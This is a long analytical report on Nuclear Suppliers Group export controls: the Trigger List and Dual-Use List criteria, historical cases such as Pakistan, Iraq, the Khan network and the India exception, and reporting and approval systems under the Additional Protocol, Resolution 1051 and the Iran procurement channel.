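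Under paragraph 6 of the Trigger List guidelines, a supplier should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing facilities, equipment or technology unless the recipient country meets at least these criteria:

- It is a party to the NPT and fully complies with it.
- The IAEA has not reported it for a serious breach of its safeguards agreement or for making inspection impossible, and the agency's board has no outstanding demands on it. A later decision by the board or the UN Security Council that the country's assurances are adequate lifts this bar.
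- It follows the NSG guidelines and has told the Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier's government that covers non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and resale.
- It has promised the supplier to apply agreed standards of physical protection.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and adheres to the accepted international safety conventions.

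These criteria exclude some countries that could buy other Trigger List items. A country needs a full-scope safeguards agreement to buy either a reactor vessel or a centrifuge, but only the centrifuge strictly requires it to belong to the NPT as well.

The third criterion is fairly easy to meet. Any government can declare that it follows the guidelines by writing to the head of the IAEA, and the NSG plays no part in verifying such declarations, according to its account in the IAEA circular.

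The recipient also needs an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than a standard safeguards agreement and requires the country to report certain nuclear exports. Until it has one, a regional nuclear accounting system approved by the IAEA's board can take its place. Before the first shipment, the supplier should consult the other NSG governments about the terms of the sale. It should also encourage the buyer to accept a plant with foreign participation instead of a purely national one.

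### The 20 percent limit and the rule against copying

Under paragraph 7, the supplier of an enrichment plant should seek an additional, legally binding promise that the plant will never produce uranium enriched above 20 percent, the level at which the IAEA begins to class uranium as highly enriched. Ordinary reactor fuel needs much lower enrichment. The promise also covers any other plant that contains the supplied equipment or uses the same technology. As far as practicable, the supplier should also try to design the plant so that it cannot exceed the limit.

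A buyer might keep to the limit in the supplied plant and build a secret copy elsewhere. For enrichment methods that had produced uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should therefore avoid handing over the enabling technology, meaning the knowledge needed to design and manufacture the equipment. They should seek terms under which the buyer can operate the plant but not replicate it. The buyer's regulators and operators still need to know how to install and run the plant safely, and the guidelines permit suppliers to share that information as long as it does not reveal the enabling technology.

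The rules are looser for enrichment methods that had not reached that scale by 2008. Countries or companies can develop them together, and the restrictions on copying apply only once the partners are about to deploy a prototype. Partners in existing or new joint enrichment companies may also share the technology among themselves.

The supplier and the buyer's country should also consult the IAEA before construction begins, so that the plant is easy to inspect. The supplier should check that the buyer's security at the site is at least as good as its own.

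Much of paragraph 7 is weaker than paragraph 6. A supplier "should not authorise" a sale to a country that fails the criteria in paragraph 6, but under paragraph 7 it need only "seek" the 20 percent promise and "avoid, as far as practicable," the transfer of manufacturing knowledge. A supplier that tried and failed to get those terms could argue that it had followed the guidelines.

### Dual-Use List items need a judgement about the buyer

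The Dual-Use List has no equivalent to the full-scope rule. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use guidelines, a government should refuse a licence if a buyer in a non-nuclear-weapon state wants the item for a nuclear explosive activity or an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity. A nuclear explosive activity is any work on a bomb or its components, from research to maintenance. An unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity is work such as building or running a reactor or enrichment plant that has no obligation to accept IAEA safeguards or does not meet its obligation.

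A buyer is unlikely to admit to either purpose, so the government should also refuse if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert the item to such work or to nuclear terrorism. The guidelines do not define "unacceptable". They list factors for a licensing officer to consider, including:

- whether the country has joined the NPT or a similar treaty and has full-scope safeguards;
- whether the item suits the stated use, and whether that use suits the buyer;
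- whether the item is for an enrichment or reprocessing facility;
- whether the country's actions and policies support non-proliferation;
- whether the buyer has made secret or illegal purchases, diverted earlier goods or had an order refused;
- whether weak export controls in the country could let the item, or a copy of it, leave for somewhere else.

The second factor is often the easiest to check without a site visit. A dairy's order for maraging steel should raise questions, as should a car-parts maker's order for a machine far more accurate than its products need.

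None of these factors automatically decides whether an export is allowed. A country without full-scope safeguards cannot normally buy a Trigger List pump, but it can buy a dual-use one if the supplier's government is satisfied about the buyer and the use.

Before licensing the export of a dual-use item, the exporting government should obtain a statement from the end-user specifying what it will use the item for and where. It should also obtain an assurance that neither the item nor any replica of it will contribute to a nuclear explosive or to unsafeguarded nuclear work. The guidelines do not specify who must give this assurance, so a company's signature can be enough, whereas a Trigger List sale would need an assurance from the buyer's government.

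The location gives officials a place to check later, although the guidelines do not require anyone to visit. IAEA safeguards apply to nuclear material, so inspectors would have no routine reason to look at a lathe in a car-parts factory.

Without the reference to replicas, a buyer could copy a machine, use the copy in a weapons workshop and truthfully report that the original had never left the factory. Even with it, a supplier has little chance of discovering a copy. The NSG asks suppliers of enrichment plants to withhold the knowledge that would make copying possible, but it makes no such request for ordinary industrial goods.

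If the buyer's country does not follow the NSG guidelines, the supplier should also obtain an assurance that nobody will re-export the item or a replica without the supplier's consent. Countries that follow the guidelines are exempt, presumably because they would license the re-export themselves.

### Unlisted goods and the catch-all control

A weapons programme also needs many goods that are on neither list, including machines that fall just short of a list's thresholds. At its 2004 meeting in Göteborg, the NSG added a catch-all control to the dual-use guidelines. Each member's law should require a licence for an unlisted item if the item is, or may be, intended even partly for a nuclear explosive activity.

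The catch-all control covers less than the rules for listed goods, because it does not mention unsafeguarded fuel-cycle work. Suppose a company sells ordinary piping to an uninspected enrichment plant. The catch-all applies if the plant may be part of a bomb programme, which many officials would suspect. If they accept that the plant is only for reactor fuel, the NSG's wording does not require a licence, though a government can add its own controls.

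The catch-all also depends on someone knowing or suspecting what the buyer intends. An exporter can check a machine's specifications against a list, but it may have no way to learn that a trading company is acting for a weapons laboratory. The guidelines leave each country to decide, through its licensing practice, how the requirement works.

### What happens after a refusal

A buyer refused by one country can try another. To make this harder, the members agreed in 1992 to notify one another when they refuse a dual-use export. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *How do NSG participants exchange information?*, a government consults the member that issued the notification before approving a transfer that member has refused.

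Suppose Germany refuses to license the sale of a vacuum pump to a trading company, and the company then orders the same pump from Japan. Japanese officials would find Germany's notice of the refusal, which members can share through a secure online system, and ask German officials about it. Germany might have intelligence about the company that Japan lacks. However, Japan has agreed only to consult, and it can still grant the licence if it disagrees.

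The rule for refusals under the catch-all is weaker, since the guidelines only encourage members to share information about them. A buyer of unlisted goods may therefore find it easier to try several suppliers.

A dual-use refusal can also affect Trigger List sales. Paragraph 6 calls for particular restraint in exporting sensitive nuclear equipment to a country with companies or other bodies under active denial notifications from more than one NSG government. Suspicious orders for industrial goods can therefore count against a country that wants an enrichment plant.

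Reitmann reports that the IAEA has long wanted access to the notifications, but the members have not agreed because some worry about the security of commercially sensitive information. He also finds that members share less with one another as their relations worsen, which raises the chance that one government will unknowingly approve a sale that another would have warned against.

### What the NSG can and cannot enforce

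The guidelines are not legally binding in themselves, but they become so when a member writes them into its export law or when two governments include their conditions in a nuclear supply agreement. A safeguards agreement with the IAEA is also binding. A buyer can therefore have legal obligations even though the suppliers have only promised one another to follow the guidelines.

The NSG leaves licensing decisions to its members and does not check whether they apply the guidelines correctly. It also has no way to limit supply. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in 2002 that voluntary export control groups cannot enforce their members' commitments, and cited Russia's sale of nuclear fuel to India as a clear violation.

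Russia defended its exports to India between the late 1990s and 2007 under both exceptions to the full-scope rule, claiming that a supply agreement already existed and that reactor safety was at stake. According to Reitmann, other members replied that the earlier agreement was only a framework with no concrete supply commitments, and that Russia had not shown a safety risk. The members had no body that could rule on the dispute.

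NSG members have agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting within a month if the IAEA's board finds that a buyer's country has broken its safeguards obligations, or that inspectors cannot verify that nuclear material there is still in peaceful use. The members support suspending Trigger List exports in such cases, but they recognise that the decision belongs to national governments or the UN Security Council. Because the NSG works by consensus, one member can block a stricter condition.

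### One frequency changer on both routes

The drive from the earlier example, which runs at 1,000 hertz and holds its frequency to within 0.1 percent, meets the thresholds on both lists. Suppose a British company makes it for milling spindles and a machine shop abroad orders ten. The shop's country belongs to the NPT and has full-scope safeguards, but it has no Additional Protocol, takes part in no regional accounting system and does not follow the NSG guidelines.

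The drive is a dual-use item, so it can probably be exported. The machine shop states that it will use the drives on its milling machines at a named address, and assures British officials that neither the drives nor any copies will be put to nuclear use. The officials check whether ten drives make sense for a shop of that size and whether another government has refused it. Because the shop's country does not follow the guidelines, they also obtain an assurance that nobody will re-export the drives without British consent. The shop's own government may never learn of the order.

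Now suppose the company designs a version of the drive for centrifuge motors. It performs the same, but it is on the Trigger List as equipment for an enrichment plant, so under paragraph 6 Britain should refuse to export it to that country. The buyer's promises cannot make up for the country's lack of an Additional Protocol or its government's failure to follow the guidelines.

If the buyer's country met all the criteria, the sale could go ahead only after the two governments had concluded an agreement, Britain had consulted the other NSG members, and officials had sought a binding 20 percent limit on any plant using the drives. The buyer's government would also have to give its assurances, and British exporters are told to allow about four months for these. In the United States, the new classification would move the application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

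An enrichment plant that orders the milling version is a harder case. The drive stays on the Dual-Use List because its maker did not design or prepare it for centrifuges. The officials should refuse if the plant has no safeguards obligation. If it is under safeguards, they weigh the plant's purpose as one factor, and the criteria in paragraph 6 do not automatically apply. A centrifuge operator that can make do with a standard industrial drive therefore has good reason to order one, and to do so through a machine shop if it is operating in secret.

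## How well have the two lists worked?

The lists have probably slowed several nuclear weapons programmes and helped expose some of them. They have not stopped every determined government, and researchers disagree about how much they matter.

Controls sometimes fail because the list omits goods that a programme needs. Sometimes the list covers the goods, but a government does not enforce it. Governments have also knowingly made risky sales or refused to agree on stricter rules, and a better list would not have prevented either.

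The number of refused licences is a poor measure of success. According to the NSG's account of itself, which the IAEA circulated in May, members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. This could mean that the controls rarely obstruct honest trade, or that dishonest buyers seldom apply under their own names.

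### Pakistan and Iraq before the Dual-Use List

When the NSG published its first guidelines in 1978, some members already knew that the guidelines had a gap. Officials at the London meetings had raised the problem of "grey area" goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses. But the officials never seriously discussed controlling these goods, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based largely on British government archives.

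Pakistan was already buying such goods. In 1974, A. Q. Khan had given Pakistan centrifuge designs from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and the next year he returned to run the country's enrichment programme. In 1976, British officials learned that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, another name for the frequency changers now on both lists, and inferred that it was trying to enrich uranium.

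Britain had no export control on inverters. It asked manufacturers to stop selling them to Pakistan, and in October 1978 ministers moved to control inverter exports. An official at the Department of Trade accepted this as the only practical option but doubted that it would work and worried about the effect on ordinary trade. Pakistan already had working centrifuges by the time Britain drew up a list of five other countries that it believed made inverters and six that it thought could make them, and began asking for matching controls.

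A dual-use list would have helped, but Stewart traces its absence mainly to politics. France would not make full-scope safeguards a condition of sale, and the Carter administration turned to reprocessing, which it pursued in another forum. The suppliers could have set the safeguards dispute aside and worked on dual-use goods, but they stopped meeting. Countries then adopted their own controls slowly and unevenly. In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee, but the proposal achieved little because the committee could consider only items made for nuclear use.

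Iraq exploited the same gap while it was a party to the NPT and under full-scope safeguards. It bought machine tools, metals and other industrial goods, and used them to make centrifuge parts that it could not openly import. *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (Acton, 2016) recounts that Iraq also obtained some centrifuge components from Western companies. Those sales point to poor enforcement, since the Trigger List is meant to control components made for centrifuges.

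Safeguards did not make up for the weak export controls. Inspectors concentrated on nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and Acton notes that the IAEA never claimed its powers at the time would uncover a secret programme.

After the 1991 Gulf War revealed Iraq's nuclear programme, the suppliers met in The Hague that March, and a working group drew up the dual-use arrangements in four meetings over nine months. Its chairman, Carlton Thorne, later argued that the war provided the political support for early agreement, and rejected the idea that Iraq had alerted governments to a new problem. France's decision in 1991 to join the NPT also removed the main obstacle to the full-scope rule. Although the Dual-Use List took less than a year to write, it came roughly fifteen years after Britain first noticed Pakistan's purchases.

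### Private dealers and goods below the thresholds

Khan later turned his purchasing network into a business that supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003, the authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The company that made the parts in Malaysia said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

The Trigger List was probably adequate in this case. The parts were designed for centrifuges, so they should have met the "especially designed or prepared" test even if the factory did not know their purpose. But Malaysia was not in the NSG and had no comprehensive export control law, so no licensing officer there had to apply the test. Some of Khan's middlemen were Europeans, which suggests enforcement was also weak inside the group.

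Governments responded in 2004, when the NSG adopted its catch-all control and the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have export controls. These measures addressed weaknesses, but dealers can still look for goods in many countries. Acton cites an estimate that about 110 countries can make items on the Dual-Use List, more than twice the NSG's membership. He also reports that governments are believed to have only partly dismantled Khan's network.

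Iran obtained its first centrifuge drawings from the network in 1987. It later built its own machines and bought materials and equipment abroad, often through front companies and private intermediaries. A UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran from 2010 to 2015 reported that many of the goods were just below control thresholds.

List design cannot easily prevent such purchases. Any threshold that exempts ordinary industrial goods will also exempt some that are nearly as useful as the controlled ones, and a buyer who accepts slightly worse performance can order those. Lowering the threshold would cover them, but it would also require licences for more harmless trade and leave another set of goods just below the new limit. The catch-all control helps only if someone suspects the buyer.

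*A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, published in *Strategic Trade Review*, criticises supply controls for neglecting what drives dealers to adapt. As a result, policymakers react to new methods instead of anticipating them. The NSG does try to keep up. Its licensing and customs experts meet alongside the annual plenary to compare trends in evasion, according to Reitmann.

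The NSG cites its main reforms as evidence that it responds to major crises. That is fair, but each of them followed a failure.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Controls can also lead officials to suspect a nuclear purpose where none exists. In 2001, Iraq tried to buy about 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6, each 81 millimetres across. The Dual-Use List covers tubes of such alloys with a strength of at least 460 megapascals and a diameter of more than 75 millimetres. The tubes met both conditions, and UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing them. The United States examined samples after authorities in Jordan intercepted a shipment.

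The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors. Its analysts pointed to the alloy, the secrecy of the purchase and Iraq's demand for manufacturing tolerances that seemed too strict for rockets. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tube walls were 3.3 millimetres thick, far thicker than in the rotor designs they knew, and the dimensions matched an artillery rocket that Iraq had been making for years.

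A US National Intelligence Estimate adopted the CIA's view in October 2002, though the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes. The Bush administration used the tubes in its public case for war. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, also judged in 2004 that rockets were the best explanation.

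The Dual-Use List worked as intended here. Tubes of that strength and width could contribute to a centrifuge programme, so a licensing officer who received such an order should have stopped it and asked questions. The mistake was treating a match with the list as strong evidence of Iraq's intentions.

Better parameters would have helped only a little. The entry for aluminium tubes sets no maximum wall thickness, but even the 12-millimetre limit that the NSG added to its entry for composite tubes in 2023 would not have excluded a wall of 3.3 millimetres. An order for 60,000 tubes could suggest either a large enrichment plant or rocket production, since an army can use tens of thousands of rockets. To tell the two apart, officials needed to know about Iraq's rocket production as well as about centrifuges.

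### Kemp's case that domestic skill matters more

The most serious challenge to the lists comes from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former US State Department adviser. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that nearly all countries could build a basic gas centrifuge without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could cover. The machine dates from the 1960s, and since then information about it has spread and ordinary manufacturing has improved.

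Kemp examined how centrifuges were developed in twenty countries, along with previously secret US and British government studies. According to an MIT News *3 Questions* interview with him, the research covered 21 programmes and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s.

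Two accounts of the study give different counts. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a largely favourable response, that thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report, states that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. The counts may differ because the two descriptions are not quite the same. On either count, most of the countries managed without much help or without a large industrial effort.

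If Kemp is right, the scarce resource is the ability to run a research and development programme. He told MIT News that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. An embargo on parts can make such problems worse, but it hinders a country with competent engineers and managers much less. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why countries seek nuclear weapons, including the threats they face and the status they hope to gain.

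However, the countries most able to build centrifuges alone have not usually caused the most concern. Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, which never built nuclear weapons. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all drew on foreign designs or parts. *Parsing Hype* (2010), Carnegie's description of an event, covers Matthew Kroenig and David Albright's discussion of how governments, companies and illicit networks help countries that seek nuclear weapons, which rarely build their programmes alone.

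These findings are compatible, because Kemp describes what countries could do, while Kroenig and Albright describe what weapons seekers have usually done. Kemp could reply that Pakistan and the others bought foreign technology because it was available, and would otherwise have built simpler machines. The historical record cannot settle this. But a government that wants a weapon soon has good reason to prefer a tested design and imported parts, and controls can make that route slower and riskier.

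According to Nextgov, Kemp thinks export controls help limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of enrichment methods that do not use centrifuges, and he does not want to abolish them. His argument is therefore strongest against relying on the lists to keep a country from ever building a basic enrichment plant.

### Evidence of delay and detection

The limit on high-performance machines could be important. Urenco's early centrifuges each produced one separative work unit (a measure of enrichment effort) a year or less, and by 2004 its best machines were approaching 100, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. A country restricted to the early type would need about a hundred times as many centrifuges to do the same work. It would have to make or buy more parts and maintain more machines, which would give others more chances to notice.

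Controls also make countries spend more time and money before a plant opens. Jenkins reports Kemp's view that they force countries to develop technology themselves and spend time solving the resulting problems. Acton estimates that developing meaningful enrichment capacity costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen information and components. Not all of that cost is due to export controls, since centrifuges would be expensive in an open market too.

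Acton thinks tighter NSG rules and better national controls after 1991 have "almost certainly helped to slow" the secret programmes discovered since then. The dates of two programmes fit that judgement. Pakistan had working centrifuges about four years after Khan supplied the first designs, at a time when suppliers had few dual-use controls. Iran got its first drawings in 1987 but did not announce reactor-grade enrichment until 2006.

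That comparison overstates the effect of the lists. A working centrifuge is an earlier milestone than reactor-grade uranium, Khan knew the technology first-hand, and Iran suspended enrichment for part of the period while it negotiated with European governments. Iran also later acquired about 19,000 centrifuges, according to Jenkins. The controls probably delayed Iran by years, but nobody can say how many.

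Delay has some value even if a country eventually builds a nuclear weapon. New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education* compares non-proliferation to medicine, which extends lives but cannot prevent death. The time gained is more useful if governments use it to negotiate or to reduce the country's reasons for wanting a weapon.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) makes the broadest statistical case for supplier cooperation. Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, then compared the trade with the spread of nuclear weapons. Of the ten countries that acquired weapons, seven did so between 1945 and 1974 and two more by 1990. After that, only North Korea acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up.

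Gheorghe argues that competing sellers offer buyers better products, lower prices and looser conditions. In the 1950s, India let Western suppliers know about one another's offers and invited Soviet leaders to visit while it negotiated with the United States. As a result, India secured better technology and terms. Once the main suppliers followed common rules, a buyer could no longer use one supplier's offer to get a better deal from another, and sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply.

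This is good evidence that restraint among suppliers matters, but it does not show that the Dual-Use List works, because Gheorghe's counts cover whole facilities and exclude trade in components. Ten nuclear-armed states are also a small sample, and other things changed after 1974, as the NPT gained members and the superpowers cooperated more closely. Jenkins gives much of the credit to the treaty, and thinks its members see a shared security benefit in avoiding a nuclear arms race with their neighbours.

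Pakistan's experience fits both Gheorghe's argument and Kemp's. Under US pressure, France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant that could have given Pakistan plutonium. Pakistan pursued uranium enrichment instead, using stolen designs and ordinary industrial goods. Supplier restraint blocked the more conspicuous plutonium route but could not stop enrichment while those goods were uncontrolled.

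Purchases can expose a programme even when controls fail to stop it. Britain learned about Pakistan's centrifuges from Pakistan's search for inverters, before any dual-use list existed. A list makes such clues easier to collect, because exporters must bring certain orders to officials, and members can compare the orders they have refused. It also gives a secret buyer a reason to use intermediaries, whose mistakes or arrests may reveal the programme. These clues are especially valuable for finding centrifuge plants, which Kemp considers enormously difficult to detect.

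### The exception for India

India could not meet the NSG's full-scope condition because it kept military facilities outside inspection, and it had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States still announced in July 2005 that it wanted civil nuclear trade with India, and it later asked the NSG for an exception.

The members agreed in September 2008. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that had objected, and any one of them could have blocked the decision under the consensus rule, but they gave way under strong US pressure. A formal veto was of limited use to a small country that did not want a prolonged dispute with Washington.

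According to the NSG, India undertook in return to separate its civil nuclear facilities from the rest, place them under IAEA safeguards and accept an Additional Protocol. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, follow the NSG guidelines and support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. Members may now sell Trigger List and dual-use items to India for its safeguarded civil facilities, and they report approved Trigger List sales to one another.

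Supporters could reasonably say that the deal brought more Indian reactors under inspection and committed a potential supplier to the group's export rules. Critics replied that imported fuel would let India keep more of its own uranium for weapons. Safeguards cannot easily address this problem, because inspectors at a civil reactor can check where imported uranium goes but cannot control how India uses its domestic supply. Critics also objected that India would get access to nuclear trade that other countries had earned by giving up the right to build a bomb.

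The group waived the full-scope condition under pressure from its most powerful member but kept it as a rule for everyone else. China has since agreed to supply Pakistan with more reactors. It said that an agreement it made before joining the NSG in 2004 covered the first of these sales, much as Russia had defended its exports to India. Acton still treats two of the Chinese agreements as violations. Neither list design nor weak customs enforcement explains these sales, because reactors are clearly on the Trigger List and the Chinese government knew who the buyer was.

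India now wants to join the NSG, and US support for its bid has made consensus harder to reach, according to The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*. The article recommends transparent, technical criteria for new members. Members would still have to make a political judgement about whether a nuclear-armed country outside the NPT could meet those criteria.

The dispute adds to an older complaint about fairness. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, say the balance between preventing proliferation, promoting peaceful nuclear technology and achieving disarmament has long been contested under the NPT. Countries without nuclear weapons worry that suppliers will deny them useful technology, and Acton points out that some of these countries can make sensitive components themselves. The NSG therefore needs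 cooperation from governments that had no say in its rules, and exceptions for favoured countries make that cooperation harder to get.

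## How have binding agreements used the lists?

The NSG guidelines are not binding, but three other instruments that use similar lists are: the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1996 UN Security Council resolution on Iraq, and the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. These instruments use lists for restrictions, which forbid a transfer unless someone approves it, and for declaration requirements, which allow the transfer but oblige a government to report it so that inspectors can compare the report with what they find.

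| | Additional Protocol | Resolution 1051 on Iraq | Iran procurement channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | declaration | declaration, on top of an embargo | approval, with notice alone for some sales |
| Who reports | exporting government; importing government confirms if asked | Iraq and the exporting government | exporting government |
| When | up to 60 days after the end of each quarter | before shipment | before the sale |
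| Dual-use exports | outside the rules | inside the rules | inside the rules |
| Who can check the end use | IAEA, to resolve a question | UN inspectors and the IAEA, anywhere in Iraq | IAEA for Trigger List items; exporting government for dual-use items |

### Factories and exports under the Additional Protocol

A country with an Additional Protocol must tell the IAEA about certain factories as well as its nuclear material. The standard text, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), has two lists. The first, Annex I, names fifteen activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, reactor control rods or nuclear-grade graphite. The government must describe the scale of operations at each location where these activities take place, even if the factory exports nothing and so would not appear in export licence records.

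Annex II of the protocol lists equipment and materials whose export the government must report. The IAEA's board took the list from a 1993 voluntary reporting scheme, which drew on the Trigger List. The Dual-Use List has no equivalent in the protocol. If the British company in the earlier example sold its centrifuge drives abroad, Britain would report the sale to the IAEA, but it would not report a sale of drives that perform identically but are made for milling spindles.

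Governments must declare their Annex I activities within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update the declaration by 15 May each year. They report Annex II exports quarterly, within 60 days of the quarter's end, so the IAEA may not learn until the end of May about equipment exported on 1 January. Each report gives the item, quantity, date and place of intended use. The IAEA can ask the importing government to confirm these details, and the government has 60 days to answer.

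The reporting thresholds can be far higher than the licensing ones. A government reports graphite exports only when those to one country exceed 30 tonnes in twelve months, whereas the Trigger List covers graphite from 1 kilogram.

Inspectors may not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". They can visit an Annex I factory, or the place where an imported item is in use, to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They normally let the government explain first, and then give at least 24 hours' notice. At the site they can look around, take environmental samples and examine production and shipping records. If the government cannot provide access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency in another way.

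The protocol is partly out of date because its annexes do not follow the NSG's revisions automatically. The board can amend them on the advice of an expert group. The 1997 text describes centrifuge rotors as 75 to 400 millimetres across, while the NSG's present limit is 650. A government that read Annex II literally might not report a rotor wider than 400 millimetres.

The protocol also binds only governments that accept it, and the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of its measures to adopt. Iran applied it under the 2015 deal but stopped in February 2021, according to *Letter dated 24 June 2021 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Byrne Nason, 2021), by the Irish ambassador who then oversaw the deal's UN resolution. The IAEA must protect commercial secrets, and no public total of declared exports appears to exist.

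### Notifying sales to Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council barred Iraq from rebuilding its nuclear, chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. The UN Special Commission and the IAEA were to monitor the ban indefinitely. The Council expected to lift its trade embargo eventually, which would let Iraq import dual-use goods again.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051 (1996)* set up a system, binding on every country, to track those imports. Its purpose was to give inspectors information in time to use it. The detailed rules, in the Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1995), call the system "not a regime for international licensing".

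Iraq and the supplier's government each had to report a sale before shipment, naming the supplier, the item, the end-user and the expected date. Iraq was to file early and give the supplier a reference number, so that a joint office in New York could match the two reports and spot any sale that only one side had reported. If goods were redirected to Iraq in transit, the country they were passing through had to report them.

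Iraq had to report everything in the monitoring plans, including items described only in general terms. Its suppliers' governments had to report only the goods that the lists identified specifically, because the drafters did not want to overload them with paperwork.

These lists also covered chemical, biological and missile goods, but they divided items much as the NSG does, into "dedicated-use" and dual-use. Iraq could import goods of either kind for permitted work if both it and the exporting country gave notice. Items the Council had prohibited stayed under embargo, with limited exceptions that needed the Special Commission's consent.

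The inspection powers went far beyond those of the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, tag imported machines and make Iraq hold a shipment unopened until they arrived. If they found an item that Iraq had failed to report, they would presume it was for a prohibited purpose, and Iraq could lose it.

A declaration could also lead to something close to a restriction, because the joint office could add up Iraq's purchases. If Iraq bought more of a dual-use item than its permitted industries could use, the office would tell Iraq to stop buying it and then recommend that all governments make no new commitments to sell Iraq that item.

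The system never operated in the open trade it was meant for. Iraq had to start reporting within 60 days of the resolution, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1996 from the Secretary-General and the Director-General* (1996) dealt with the starting date for other countries. But the Security Council's sanctions committee still decided on each sale. In the Council's debate on the resolution, one speaker predicted that the mechanism would encourage companies to trade with Iraq once Iraq had complied. Instead, the inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and the Council kept the embargo until after the 2003 invasion. The notifications were confidential, and no public count of them seems to exist.

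### Approving sales to Iran

In the 2015 deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal calls Iran's nuclear measures voluntary, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* made its trade rules binding on every country.

For ten years, a government whose companies wanted to sell Iran an item on either NSG list generally needed the Council's approval first. The same applied to unlisted goods if the government judged that they could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water work outside the deal. The procedure, known as the procurement channel, appears in *Annex IV* of the deal, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) publishes:

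1. The exporting government sent the Council a proposal that named the item, the exporter, the importer, and the use and its location. An Iranian authority certified the use. According to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), the working rules of the deal's governing body, this was Iran's atomic energy organisation for nuclear purchases and its industry ministry for others.
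2. A Procurement Working Group, made up of Iran and the six powers, had 20 working days to respond, or 30 if a member asked for more time.
3. If nobody objected, the group recommended approval. After an objection, two members could refer the proposal to the Joint Commission, but the commission decided by consensus, so one opponent could still block the sale.
4. The Council had five working days to reject a recommendation by resolution. Otherwise the recommendation took effect.

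Any permanent member of the Council could veto a resolution of rejection, so in practice the working group made the decision.

The deal required different checks after delivery for items on each list. Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where Trigger List items were used. It had to let the exporting government verify the use of dual-use items, and the Joint Commission could send experts to help. Exporting governments had to secure this right to verify before a sale but did not have to exercise it, and each had to agree with Iran on how the checks would work.

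Some sales required notice to the Council but not its approval. A government could supply equipment for light-water reactors, the ordinary type of power reactor, and tell the Council within ten days of the sale. For agreed work at the Fordow enrichment plant and the Arak reactor, it had to give notice ten days in advance. *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2016, later updated) reports that Russia pressed for the Fordow and Arak exemptions with Chinese help. Albright and Stricker considered these sites more sensitive than Iran's power reactors, and Russia and China were to do the work there. Bargaining seems to have influenced which goods needed approval as much as technical risk did.

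### How much trade the channel handled

The U.N. procurement channel for Iran received very few requests, although the Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions about Iran Deal* had warned that their volume could put enormous stress on the reviewers. Albright and Stricker counted 16 proposals by mid-June 2017, about a year and a half after the channel opened. About two thirds came from Germany. The proposals covered machine tools, frequency changers and carbon fibre, among other goods, and six were for Iran's car industry.

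Governments were submitting more proposals when the United States left the deal on 8 May 2018. Eight more arrived in the second half of 2017, according to the United Nations. Another 13 had arrived by June 2018, bringing the total to 37, according to King's College London's *Latest report of the UNSG on UNSCR2231* (2018). Only 15 followed in the next three years. Byrne Nason reported that by June 2021 the Council had approved 37 of the 52 proposals and rejected five, and governments had withdrawn the other ten.

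US sanctions are the most likely reason for the decline, because a European toolmaker that sold to Iran risked losing its American business. They do not explain the slow start, which VCDNP's *The JCPOA Procurement Channel*, a summary of an expert talk, attributes partly to the time governments needed to set up the procedures. The United Nations also found in late 2017 that many companies did not understand the resolution.

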